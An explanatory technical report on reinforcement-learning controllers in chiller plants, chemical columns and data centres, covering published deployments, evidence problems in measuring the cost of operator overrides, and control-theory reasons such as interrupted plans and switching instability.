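# Learned controllers in industrial plants, and how human intervention can degrade their performance

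## How plants are controlled and where a learned controller fits

A learned controller is software that runs physical equipment using a rule it learned from recorded data or in a simulation, rather than one an engineer wrote. Some chemical plants, gas plants and cooling systems now run on such controllers. People supervise them and can intervene by switching the controller off, replacing one of its actions, or changing the limits within which it works. This protects the plant if the controller fails, but a person who intervenes at the wrong moment or misjudges the plant's condition can leave it running worse than if nobody had intervened. How much worse depends partly on the older control system, most of which stays in place around the learned controller.

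### From sensor to valve

The cooling plant of a large building is one example. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail a learned controller that ran two such plants. Chilled water circulates through the building and picks up heat from the air. A chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves that heat into a second loop of water. This loop carries the heat to cooling towers outside, where evaporation releases it.

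Suppose that the air leaving one cooling coil should be at 55°F and a sensor reads 57°F. A small controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, and opens a valve so that more chilled water flows through the coil. The sensor reads again and the cycle repeats. This is a feedback loop, and in industry the controller inside it usually follows the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, write it as

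$$u_t = K_p e_t + \frac{K_p}{\tau_i}\sum_{k=0}^{t} e_k + K_p\tau_d\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

where $u_t$ is the command to the valve and $e_t$ is the error, setpoint minus measurement, here −2. Take an invented gain $K_p$ of −5 percentage points of valve opening per degree (negative, because warm air calls for more cold water). The first term then opens the valve by 10 points. The second adds up past errors: with $\tau_i$ at 10 steps, it opens the valve one further point at every step for as long as the air stays two degrees warm, and so removes an error that the first term alone would leave standing. The third looks at the trend. If the air was three degrees too warm a step ago and is now two, the error is already shrinking, and with $\tau_d$ at 0.5 the term takes back 2.5 points to prevent an overshoot.

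Fixed gains suit a process that stays near one operating point. When conditions change, a PID loop often needs retuning, which many loops do not get. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, a conference abstract from the automation vendor Yokogawa, van der Bijl cites expert estimates that more than 65% of industrial loops underperform and that up to 30% run in manual mode. Yokogawa sells a remedy, so the figures need some caution, but they indicate that hand control was common before learned controllers arrived.

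A plant has many control loops, and a distributed control system (DCS) connects them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a supervisory controller in the DCS that sends setpoints to field controllers around the site and collects their data. In a building, the building management system does this. Loops can also be nested, so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of another.

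Chemical plants often choose the top-level setpoints with advanced process control (APC), software that coordinates several loops at once. Its main form, model predictive control, uses a fitted model of the process to predict the effects of possible adjustments, picks the best ones within the limits, and sends setpoints to the PID loops. Most chiller plants use a simpler list of hand-written rules, called the sequence of operations, to determine when each machine starts and what setpoint it gets. Operators monitor the plant on screens, where they can change setpoints and controller parameters, or switch a loop to manual and position the valve themselves.

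A separate safety system operates alongside these layers. NIST describes the safety instrumented system, typical of chemical works, refineries and nuclear sites, as sensors, logic and final devices such as valves that bring the process to a safe state when a reading passes a preset threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of ordinary control so that a failure in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate. Interlocks are automatic protections of this kind. For example, one might stop a chiller when water no longer flows through it, regardless of commands from a controller or operator. In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the building management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment.

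### Two places for a learned controller

A learned controller can choose the setpoints and leave the PID loops to carry them out. Luo and colleagues built a system that did this, choosing twelve values every five minutes, including a water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the flow of condenser water, and the number of towers and pumps to run. Alternatively, the learned controller can replace the PID loops and move valves directly. Van der Bijl reports broadly this kind of control on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. Experienced staff had run the column by hand because neither PID nor APC could control it.

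Bloor and colleagues combined a trained network with a PID controller. The network continually adjusts the three PID parameters, and the PID rule still issues the command. In simulations of a stirred chemical reactor, this combination tracked setpoints better than either a PID controller with fixed parameters or a network acting alone, including on setpoint paths outside the training range.

Which level is better depends on the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for simulated liquid cooling in data centres, found that learned control without access to the valves kept temperatures in the desired range less well than the hand-written baseline. Adding access to the valves at each group of servers improved the result. However, this was one simulated system, and Luo and colleagues beat a hand-written baseline on real plants with a learned controller that chose setpoints.

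The level at which a learned controller acts also affects what happens when someone switches it off. If it only chooses setpoints, the PID loops below it keep holding the last setpoints they received until the fallback (the simpler controller that takes over) supplies new ones. If it was moving the valve itself, nothing controls the temperature until another controller or a person takes over the valve.

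### Reinforcement learning in a chiller plant

In reinforcement learning, a controller is trained by trying actions and receiving a measured reward. It learns to choose actions that bring a high total reward over time.

The *state* is what the controller observes, here 50 sensor readings such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on, which the engineers selected from 176 available. The *action* is the set of twelve values above. The *reward* is the negative of the energy the plant uses in the next five minutes, so less energy means more reward. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum

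$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight, and $T$ is the *planning horizon*, the point at which the controller stops counting. The *action value*, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. A controller with accurate action values can choose well by comparing them.

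Condenser water temperature is one setting a controller can learn to adjust. Colder water takes more fan power at the towers but lets the chillers use less, and the best balance depends on load, weather and the number of machines running. The hand-written rules kept this setpoint constant. The learned controller varied it, setting it lower on average, and this was associated with lower total power use.

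Besides reducing energy use, the controller must satisfy *constraints*. Luo and colleagues used 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. The software can easily guarantee a limit on an action, such as a maximum setpoint, by never proposing anything beyond it. A limit on a reading is harder to guarantee. The water temperature fifteen minutes from now, for example, depends on weather and demand as well as on the action, so the controller can only predict whether the temperature will stay within the limit.

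At each step the system generates up to 100,000 permitted actions. Ten neural networks, alike in design but trained from different random starting points, predict for each action the energy use and the constrained readings over the next fifteen minutes. The software throws out every action whose predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, crosses a limit. From the remaining set $A_t$ it normally takes

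$$a_t = \arg\max_{a\in A_t}\left(-\mu_E^a - \alpha\,\sigma_E^a\right)$$

where $\mu_E^a$ is the mean predicted energy use, $\sigma_E^a$ is the disagreement among the networks, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for disagreement. It therefore prefers actions that look cheap and about which the networks agree. In 5% of steps it reverses the sign of that penalty and draws at random among promising but uncertain actions, in order to learn about them.

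Looking fifteen minutes ahead is not enough to decide whether to turn off a chiller. To protect the machines, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so turning one off requires knowing that the others can meet the cooling demand for that long. The engineers left this decision to hand-written rules, so even this "learned" controller is partly conventional.

It is not always clear which controllers count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the term to the controllers at the two chiller plants, but not to Google's earlier data-centre cooling system, because no public primary source has ruled out ordinary predictive control for that system. Luo and colleagues, however, call the two algorithms similar. The distinction matters little for the effects of human intervention, since both systems use trained networks to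 choose actions.

### Where the experience comes from

Bloor and colleagues note that, for safety, developers of chemical process controllers usually train them in a simulator. There, a controller can make mistakes without doing damage and collect the many samples it needs. But the simulator may miss features of the real process, and the controller then meets situations unlike those it trained on, a problem known as distribution shift.

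Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and began with less than a year of stored records from the hand-written rules. The rules nearly always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so the records contained little variety. Networks trained on them predicted energy use well from the state, but their predictions did not depend on the actions and so could not be used to choose between them. Ordinary measures of prediction error did not reveal this fault. The team found it by changing one action in a fixed situation and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. For instance, two chillers draw more power than one at a load of 200 tons of cooling, but less at 800 tons.

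The engineers also retrained the controller every day while it ran the plant. Eventually they discarded the old records and used data from the controller's own behaviour, which was more varied. They did this even though the old records were about ten times as plentiful and the controller generated only around 300 samples a day. Savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues give the additional data, software fixes and autumn weather as possible reasons.

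### Kinds of intervention

The crudest intervention is to stop the controller. In the two chiller plants, hand-written rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. The building-systems company, Trane, or the developers could disable it at any time if they were uneasy about its choices. The software also disabled itself after an excessive constraint violation or when it could find no permitted action. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before the learned controller could resume, a step known as handback.

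A person can instead override the controller in the strict sense, which means leaving it running but replacing a single action, for example by typing in a different chiller temperature.

Changing limits or targets is a less direct intervention, since the controller still chooses its actions, but from a different set or towards a different goal. Luo and colleagues did this repeatedly, and their experience shows that well-meant limits can do harm. Facility managers had never had to write their requirements as inequalities, and some of the resulting constraints contradicted each other, leaving the controller with no permitted action. Others prohibited the learned controller from taking actions that the hand-written rules took freely. The engineers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

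In advisory mode, the controller only recommends actions, and people intervene by refusing them. Google's cooling system started out this way, with data-centre managers deciding whether to carry out each suggestion, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with agencies from six other countries, urges more caution once a system acts directly, because problems can grow before operators notice them. Engineers often call direct action "closed loop", meaning that the system acts without a person approving each step. In control theory, the phrase means only that a loop uses feedback, as the thermostat-like valve controller described above does.

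Finally, people can correct the controller by showing it what it should have done or by rating what it did. These corrections serve as training data, so they affect the controller's behavior only after the policy is retrained. Luo and colleagues mention human feedback only as an idea for future work.

One act can belong to more than one of these kinds. If a controller retrains every night on everything that happened that day, an operator's override also becomes training data, whether or not the operator intended it to.

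### What "degrade" can mean

While it lasts, an intervention can make the plant costlier to run or its product worse. It can also cause more constraint violations, such as water that is too warm. Even if it does neither at the time, it can impair what the controller learns for later. An intervention can improve one of these while worsening another, as a case from the chiller plants shows. The water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, but the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The learned controller had accounted for this and set the chiller to 47°F, which delivered water at 45°F. An operator who saw 47 on the screen and remembered the limit might type in 45. The supply would then fall to 43°F, which is further below the limit but wastes energy. If the override stayed in place for weeks, the controller would also gather no new data on the correct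 setting.

Whether overrides degrade performance depends just as much on what the result is compared with. Suppose that on a given day a plant would use 100 units of energy under conventional control, 91 under the learned controller alone, 95 under the learned controller with a few overrides, and 104 under a person working alone. The overrides degrade performance compared with the uninterrupted controller, but the supervised system still uses less energy than conventional control or the person alone. The first comparison is relevant to deciding whether to restrict overrides, and the other two to deciding whether to install the system at all.

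Published savings use different baselines. Luo and colleagues measured savings of 9% and 13% against hand-written rules that engineers had already tuned, and they expect larger gains over an average plant. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, compared Google's system with the data centres' own past performance, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites early learned controllers that beat manually configured settings. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a human intervention. The chiller trials come closest because they alternated daily between learned and conventional control, but the analysis excluded the two hours after each change to keep one controller's effects out of the other's score. This makes the comparison between controllers fair, but it also excludes the period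 when a switch would do damage.

Counting operator interventions does not show whether they make control worse. *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026), an article by Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, proposes adding up mode switches, setpoint changes and manual output changes. It treats a high total chiefly as a symptom of bad tuning, sticking valves or noisy signals. If so, operators intervene most where control is already poor, and a plant's poor results may have come before its many interventions.

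## What plants run by learned controllers have reported

The longest public record of a learned controller in a chemical plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The company and its supplier Yokogawa have described the project in press releases, a customer interview and a conference talk. They explain in reasonable detail how they introduced the controller and how much steam it saves, but mention human intervention only in passing.

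### The butadiene column at ENEOS Materials

A distillation column at the plant separates butadiene from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, because swings can spoil the product. The column runs on waste heat as far as possible and on steam for the rest, and a sudden change in the weather can upset the balance. Operators used to prevent this by adjusting two valves by hand, which Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes as a heavy workload. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored account of a 2026 talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura, reports that they made an adjustment about every 15 minutes. Sakura said that his team picked the column because it needed so much manual adjustment, and that they did not want to replace PID or APC loops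 that already worked.

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the controller in it with a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. They then checked the controller's choices against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. If they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit, they retrained it.

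For the next six months the controller ran in advisory mode. Operators read its proposed valve positions and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. They presumably rejected some, but the companies' accounts do not give a number or describe what happened afterwards.

The first closed-loop run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At the old rate, operators would have adjusted the valves more than 3,300 times in that period. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the product had met its specifications throughout and that "basically, no human intervention was required". Four years later, Sakura made the narrower claim that there had been no manual takeover. Neither statement quite rules out that an engineer changed one of the controller's limits, which would be an intervention but not a takeover.

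In the customer interview, a member of the production team says operators phoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. He does not say what he told them, but the run continued. He adds that operators are now comfortable leaving the work to the controller.

These calls came after half a year in advisory mode and a review that had asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. Some moves evidently still looked abnormal. One reason may be that, according to the plant's staff, the controller can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. A coordinated move may look like a mistake to someone used to moving one valve and waiting for the effect. An unfamiliar move is therefore weak evidence of a fault. But the episode doesn't show that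 the operators were wrong to worry, since nobody found out what stopping the controller would have done.

The column went back under the controller after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) reported on almost a year of operation. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and steam use and related CO2 emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. A footnote defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure may not apply to all the steam the plant uses. The figure also compares different periods, so changes in feed or equipment could account for part of the difference.

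By 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura said that it had caused no problems. It may not have been the same controller throughout. According to the 2023 announcement, the control model remained usable after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but according to the customer interview, a new and more stable version started up in April 2022. These may refer to different shutdowns. The staff also describe continuing work on the model, so the controller's record partly reflects the work of the engineers who maintain it.

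The team was relaxed about failure because, in their words, they could "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". For this column, normal operation meant a person working two valves by hand. If manual control still used as much steam as it once did, returning to it permanently would raise the steam needed to hold the level by about two thirds, from 60 units to 100. This figure is of little use for estimating the effect of an hour-long takeover, which depends on what the operator does and how long the column takes to settle afterwards.

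### The Fadhili gas plant

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same algorithm on a larger process. Engineer Live's *AI agency*, a trade article that relies on the companies' own account, describes several learned controllers working on the acid gas removal unit. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then drives them out so the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them one part of the unit at a time, and connected them to the existing DCS without changing its interlocks.

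Preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use. Operators also report far fewer manual interventions, but the article gives no count, period or baseline for these. Interventions can be expected to fall whenever software takes over adjustments that people used to make, whether or not it makes them well, so the reported drop mostly confirms that the controllers have taken over this work.

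### Google's change from advice to control

Google had people carry out a learned controller's recommendations for about two years before letting the software act directly. Jim Gao led the work and now runs Phaidra, which sells similar controllers. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, he says the 2016 pilot, during that early period, cut energy use by 40% in a couple of data centres, within the temperature and equipment limits that operators already observed.

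Gao also recalls looking at recommendations with plant operators at a data centre in Iowa that seemed plainly wrong. They assumed the system had learned badly, but since they had made the trip, they tried its settings anyway, and energy use fell. The operators at Yokkaichi had a similar reaction. In advisory mode, a puzzled operator can block a good recommendation by doing nothing, whereas in closed loop the operator has to step in to stop it. Gao's story is an anecdote from someone with a product to sell, and he would have less reason to retell a case in which the odd recommendation was wrong.

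Gamble and Gao give the operators' workload as the reason for the move to direct control in 2018. The operators had learned some useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Gao says in the interview that they were tired of checking their email every 15 minutes for the next instruction. Neither account claims that the operators' vetting had reduced the savings.

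Under direct control, the energy used per ton of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The pilot with human approval had saved 40%, but the difference isn't good evidence that human approval helped, because the engineers had deliberately confined the direct controller to a narrower operating range for safety and the pilot covered only a couple of sites. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase in savings from 12% to 30% to additional training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. There was no parallel period of conventional control to check this explanation against.

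Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, one of which lets operators switch from AI control to on-site rules whenever they like. They do not report how often operators have used it or what happened to energy use when they did.

### Trials with a built-in comparison

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence on energy, because they ran their learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules in the same plants during the same months. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the two controllers ran on alternate days for three months, so both faced similar weather and weekly patterns of demand.

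Some differences remained, and the team dealt with them by sorting the hours into groups by outdoor temperature and building load and comparing the controllers only within a group. The overall saving can be written as

$$S=\sum_b w_b\,\frac{E_b^{\text{rules}}-E_b^{\text{learned}}}{E_b^{\text{rules}}}$$

where $E_b$ is the average hourly energy use in group $b$ under each controller and $w_b$ is the share of time that falls in that group. A run of hot days under one controller therefore does not count against it.

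The savings of 9% and 13% give a rough estimate of how much consumption rises if someone switches the learned controller off in the morning and leaves the plant under the rules all day. If the learned controller uses 91 units where the rules use 100, switching it off raises consumption by about 10%. At the other site, with 87 units against 100, the increase is about 15%. These figures apply to a switch that the experimenters scheduled in advance, to a fallback that engineers had already tuned. They also leave out the transition, since the analysis dropped the two hours after every handover, which is about a twelfth of the data with one handover a day.

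The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. On hot days with high demand, the equipment runs close to capacity and a controller has fewer choices, although the learned controller still did better than the rules. Stopping it on a hot, busy afternoon would therefore waste less energy than stopping it on a mild evening. If operators tend to step in when the plant is under strain, the average saving probably overstates the energy lost when they stop the controller. But the danger of letting the water get too warm is likely to be greatest at those times.

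Overall, the learned controller kept within its limits about as well as the rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Part of the difficulty was that facility managers could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but could not list every unacceptable situation beforehand. What they knew could also take an awkward form once someone wrote it down. One limit on a temperature $T$ had the form

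$$T \le \min\bigl(c,\; 3+g(x)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is a cap and $g(x)$ is a ceiling that slides in a straight line from one value to another as a second quantity $x$ moves across a set range, and stays put outside that range. Some of the values involved were sensor readings and others were the managers' own choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceiling slides from 50°F down to 42°F as $x$ rises from 60 to 80. At 70 it stands halfway, at 46. The formula adds 3 degrees, which gives 49, and then checks that the result does not exceed the cap, say 52. An error in any of these values would either prohibit good actions or permit bad ones.

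Such errors could also make the controller stop, as could faulty sensor data, some of which the team found only after noticing that the controller had stopped. A log of stops at these plants would therefore mix those caused by human unease with those caused by badly written limits or broken sensors, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test in a large commercial data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they report savings of 14–21% in cooling energy over 2,000 hours of short and long closed-loop experiments, with no violation of a safety or operating limit. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller trains only on a fixed set of past records and does not experiment on the equipment. The records had the same weakness as those Luo's team started with, covering only a narrow range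 of actions.

Zhan and colleagues responded by building some physics into the model that the controller learns from. The model predicts how conditions in the server room change from one moment to the next, and also predicts the same change in reverse. Training penalises the model when the two predictions disagree, because physical laws should hold in both directions. The model also includes a map of which sensors are near which cooling units. These restrictions rule out many false patterns that a network could otherwise find in limited data.

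The controller sets the fan speed and water valve of every cooling unit, which makes 22 values in a room with 11 units. Its reward falls with the cube of fan speed, since a fan's power consumption grows that fast, and also with the valve openings. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the corridors that supply air to the servers, the reward falls further by an amount proportional to

$$\ln\left(1+e^{\,T-\rho}\right)$$

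where $T$ is the reading and $\rho$ the safety threshold. Two degrees below the threshold this expression is 0.13, at the threshold 0.69, and two degrees above it 2.13. The controller therefore has a reason to back away before it reaches the limit. Luo's filter works differently, because it rejects an action outright if the predicted reading is too high. A penalty allows a trade between heat and energy, so safety depends on how heavily the designers weight it.

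Because safety violations are unacceptable in a working data centre, Zhan and colleagues ran their full comparison with other control methods in a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Research on overrides could use a similar room, since the owner of a working plant has little reason to allow deliberately ill-timed interventions. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the company trained its controller for airflow setpoints in a simulator because a policy that learned online might breach service requirements or let the equipment overheat.

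### Why the records do not show what an override costs

No live plant appears to have published measurements of how operators' overrides affect a learned controller's performance. The deployments described above were not designed to measure this, and most public information about them comes from firms that built, sell or own the controllers. Luo's team also worked for the developer and for Trane, although they published their method and many of their difficulties. Companies seldom announce trials that went badly, so plants where people often had to intervene are probably under-represented.

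A long run without a takeover is good evidence that the controller could handle the conditions it met. Because no one took over, the run cannot show how much a takeover would have hurt performance, or how much of the result was due to the operators' restraint. If the Yokkaichi staff had stopped the controller after the first phone call, the column might have run just as well that day, but the companies would not have had an 840-hour record to announce.

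In plants where people do intervene, comparing the hours with and without intervention makes intervention look more harmful than it is. Operators step in during a storm, after a change of feed or when a pump is failing, and those hours would have gone worse than average anyway.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a plant runs for 1,000 hours. It uses 100 units of energy in each of the 800 easy hours and 150 in each of the 200 difficult ones. Operators intervene in 40 of the easy hours and 120 of the difficult ones. Assume their interventions have no effect.

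| | Easy hours | Difficult hours | Average energy per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| With intervention | 40 | 120 | 137.5 |
| Without intervention | 760 | 80 | 104.8 |

The hours with intervention look 31% more costly only because more of them were difficult. Even if each intervention had saved 5%, those hours would still look 25% more costly, and a manager reading the log might restrict a practice that was helping.

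In statistics this is selection bias. Let $I$ be 1 in hours with an intervention and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the energy an hour would use with and without one. The difference visible in the log is

$$E[Y_1\mid I{=}1]-E[Y_0\mid I{=}0]=\underbrace{E[Y_1-Y_0\mid I{=}1]}_{\text{effect of intervening}}+\underbrace{E[Y_0\mid I{=}1]-E[Y_0\mid I{=}0]}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

The plant's owner wants to know the first term on the right. It depends on how the plant would have performed without intervention during the hours when someone intervened, which no log records. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 32.7 units.

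Matching hours by weather and load, as Luo and colleagues did, would remove part of the second term. It would not account for things operators know but sensors don't record, such as an unusual noise or a call from the unit upstream. Comparing the plant just before and just after an intervention can err in the other direction, making the intervention look more helpful than it was, because people tend to step in when a reading is at its worst and many bad readings would have improved without help. The effects of an intervention may also last beyond the hour in which it happened.

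Luo's trials avoided selection bias because control changed hands on a calendar schedule rather than when an operator chose. A trial of overrides would need something similar. For example, when an operator asks to take over and the plant is well inside its limits, the handover could be randomly assigned to happen at once or fifteen minutes later. Enough such requests would show how much taking over earlier helped or hurt, at least in conditions where waiting is safe. This would take time. In three months, Luo and colleagues could not test their own design choices separately, because each version would have had to run through a wide enough range of weather.

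### The extent of closed-loop use in 2026

Learned controllers that act without human approval remain uncommon in industrial plants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes Luo's trials as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, algorithms for data centres have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them. Zhan and colleagues write that most data centres still control each cooling unit with a PID controller, which operators tune by hand and run conservatively to avoid overheating.

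Gao, who has a commercial interest in wider use, agrees that very few reinforcement learning systems are in production outside the largest technology companies. He mainly blames poor data. Many industrial sites have plenty of sensors but delete the readings after a few months, or never clean them well enough to train on. His company's first public customer was the drug maker Merck. He says Merck had used the controller for over two years to cool a vaccine factory in Pennsylvania. An early trial at one of the factory's chiller plants showed energy savings of 16%.

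Learned controllers that run in closed loop usually control a small part of the site. At Yokkaichi the controller moves two valves on one column, and at Fadhili it works on one unit of a gas plant. Gao estimates that fixed rules are good enough for about 90% of a control system and wants AI only for the decisions that coordinate the rest. An operator who overrides one of these controllers therefore intervenes in a narrow task, while the conventional control around it continues as before.

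According to ETN, a Finnish trade publication, Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania knows of no industrial site in Finland where AI changes the computer network connecting the equipment without human approval. His customers want to know what the software proposes, why, and at what risk before they make the change themselves or let the software make it. Lindfors is describing network management, so his remarks are only indirect evidence about process control.

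Assistants based on language models, software trained on large amounts of text, have also reached control rooms, and the example documented so far advises operators. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant that Honeywell released in April for its own DCS. It combines a site's past records with live readings to warn operators of trouble ahead. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, its predictions came on average 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have sounded, and operators then took the corrective action themselves. The article does not describe the assistant moving any equipment. The assistant could still affect a learned controller in the same plant, since an early warning may prompt an operator to step in while the controller is already correcting the problem.

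## Why an intervention can worsen control while it is under way

Control theory and simulations explain how an override can do harm, although plant records do not show how much it degrades performance. Harm is possible even when the operator is careful and the learned controller is not better at every moment. An intervention can cut a plan short, disturb the plant by switching between controllers, leave a controller's internal memory out of date, or return the plant in a state that the controller rarely met in training. Each of these happens only under certain conditions, which many plants do not meet.

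### Interrupted plans

Some actions use extra energy now but save more hours later. In an invented example, a cooling plant has a tank for chilled water, and the building will need 100 units of cooling tomorrow afternoon. A unit takes 0.5 kWh to make at night, when the air outside is cool, and 0.8 kWh by day. Conventional control makes all 100 units in the afternoon, using 80 kWh. The learned controller makes 60 units overnight, using 30 kWh, and loses 10% of them as the tank warms, which leaves 54. It makes the other 46 in the afternoon, using 36.8 kWh, for a total of 66.8 kWh.

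Halfway through the night, an operator notices the chillers running hard while the building is empty and stops the controller. By then the plant has spent 15 kWh storing 30 units. If the fallback is a set of rules that don't use the tank, the afternoon still takes 80 kWh, for a total of 95 kWh, which is more than either controller would have used alone. If the operator instead stopped the controller at dawn, with the tank full, the total would be 110 kWh.

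Most of the damage comes from the fallback. If $s$ is the number of units stored when the operator steps in, the total energy is

$$C_{\text{ignore}} = 80 + 0.5s \qquad\text{or}\qquad C_{\text{use}} = 80 + 0.5s - 0.8\,(0.9s) = 80 - 0.22s$$

depending on whether the fallback ignores the tank or draws on it. With 30 units stored, the first gives 95 kWh and the second 73.4. The same stop at the same moment can therefore cost 15 kWh or save 6.6, compared with conventional control throughout.

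The plan itself can also be wrong. If the afternoon turns out cool, the building may need only 20 units. The full plan takes 30 kWh, most of it for water that nobody uses. An operator who foresees this and cancels the plan before the night run nearly halves the energy use, because making 20 units by day takes 16 kWh. But if the operator waits until halfway through the night and the fallback ignores the tank, the total is 15 plus 16, or 31 kWh, slightly more than letting the unnecessary plan finish.

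Cancelling in the evening saves 14 kWh if the afternoon is cool and loses 13.2 kWh if it is hot, so for an operator who is unsure about the weather, cancelling saves energy on average once the chance of a cool afternoon exceeds about 49%. The decision should depend on whether the operator knows something the controller does not, such as that the building will be closed the next day.

This mechanism does not apply where the effects of an action fade quickly. In the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled, a new water flow setpoint took effect within about five minutes, and the old one stopped having any influence just as fast. The order in which the chillers took turns could change only every few weeks, and the team left that decision out of the live trials. Their controller counted energy use only over a fixed period ahead, so an operator who stopped it could not interrupt any planning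 beyond that period. A controller with a longer horizon can save more energy through storage, but a badly timed stop can also waste more.

### Switching between controllers

Two controllers can each bring a plant to rest and still drive it further and further off target when they take turns. A small example shows how. Let the state of a plant be a pair of errors, such as how far a tank's level and its temperature are from their setpoints. At each time step, the errors change according to one of two matrices, depending on which controller is in charge:

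$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Under $A$, each error halves at every step, but twice the previous value of the second error is also added to the first. Starting from errors of 0 and 1, the first error takes the values 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.625 and then continues to shrink towards zero. The controller therefore increases the first error for a while as it corrects the second. $B$ does the same with the two errors exchanged, and either controller removes both errors if left alone.

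Now let them alternate at every step. The errors go from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) under $A$, to (1, 4.25) under $B$, then to (9, 2.1) and (4.5, 19.1). Each controller loses control just after it has pushed one error up and before it can bring that error down again. In the worst direction, a full cycle of one step each multiplies the size of the state by about 4.5. Longer turns change the result:

| Steps each controller holds | Change in the state over one full cycle, worst direction |
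|---|---|
| 1 | × 4.49 |
| 2 | × 4.12 |
| 3 | × 2.28 |
| 4 | × 1.01 |
| 5 | × 0.39 |

The errors still grow slightly when each turn lasts four steps, but they shrink when each lasts five. Any turn of at least five steps reduces the state to 63% of its size or less, whichever controller is in charge, so the plant settles even if the turns vary in length, as long as none is shorter than five steps. The shortest turn length that guarantees stability is called the *minimum dwell time*, and for this pair it is five steps.

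Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, describe the general result for linear systems, in which errors combine by fixed multiples as they do here. If each controller is stable by itself, the whole system is stable when the gaps between switches are long enough. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the corresponding theorem for systems that move in discrete steps. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) sets out the usual intuition that a switch adds energy to the system, which the controller then needs time to dissipate.

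The argument can be made exact. For each controller $p$, choose a measure $V_p$ of how far the plant is from its target, such that $V_p$ falls steadily at a rate of at least $2\lambda_0$ while that controller is in charge. Mathematicians call this a Lyapunov function. The two controllers have different measures, so at a switch the plant may suddenly score worse, but by no more than some factor $\mu$. After $N$ switches in a time $T$, the score is at most

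$$V(T)\le \mu^{N}e^{-2\lambda_0 T}\,V(0)$$

which tends to zero if the average time between switches exceeds $\ln\mu/(2\lambda_0)$. If, for example, a switch can quadruple the score and each controller reduces it at a rate of 10% a minute, switches need to be about 14 minutes apart on average.

People do not space their actions evenly, and an operator may take over, hand back and take over again within a minute. Hespanha and Morse showed that linear systems tolerate this as long as the number of switches $N$ between any two times $\tau$ and $t$ satisfies

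$$N \le N_0+\frac{t-\tau}{\tau_D}$$

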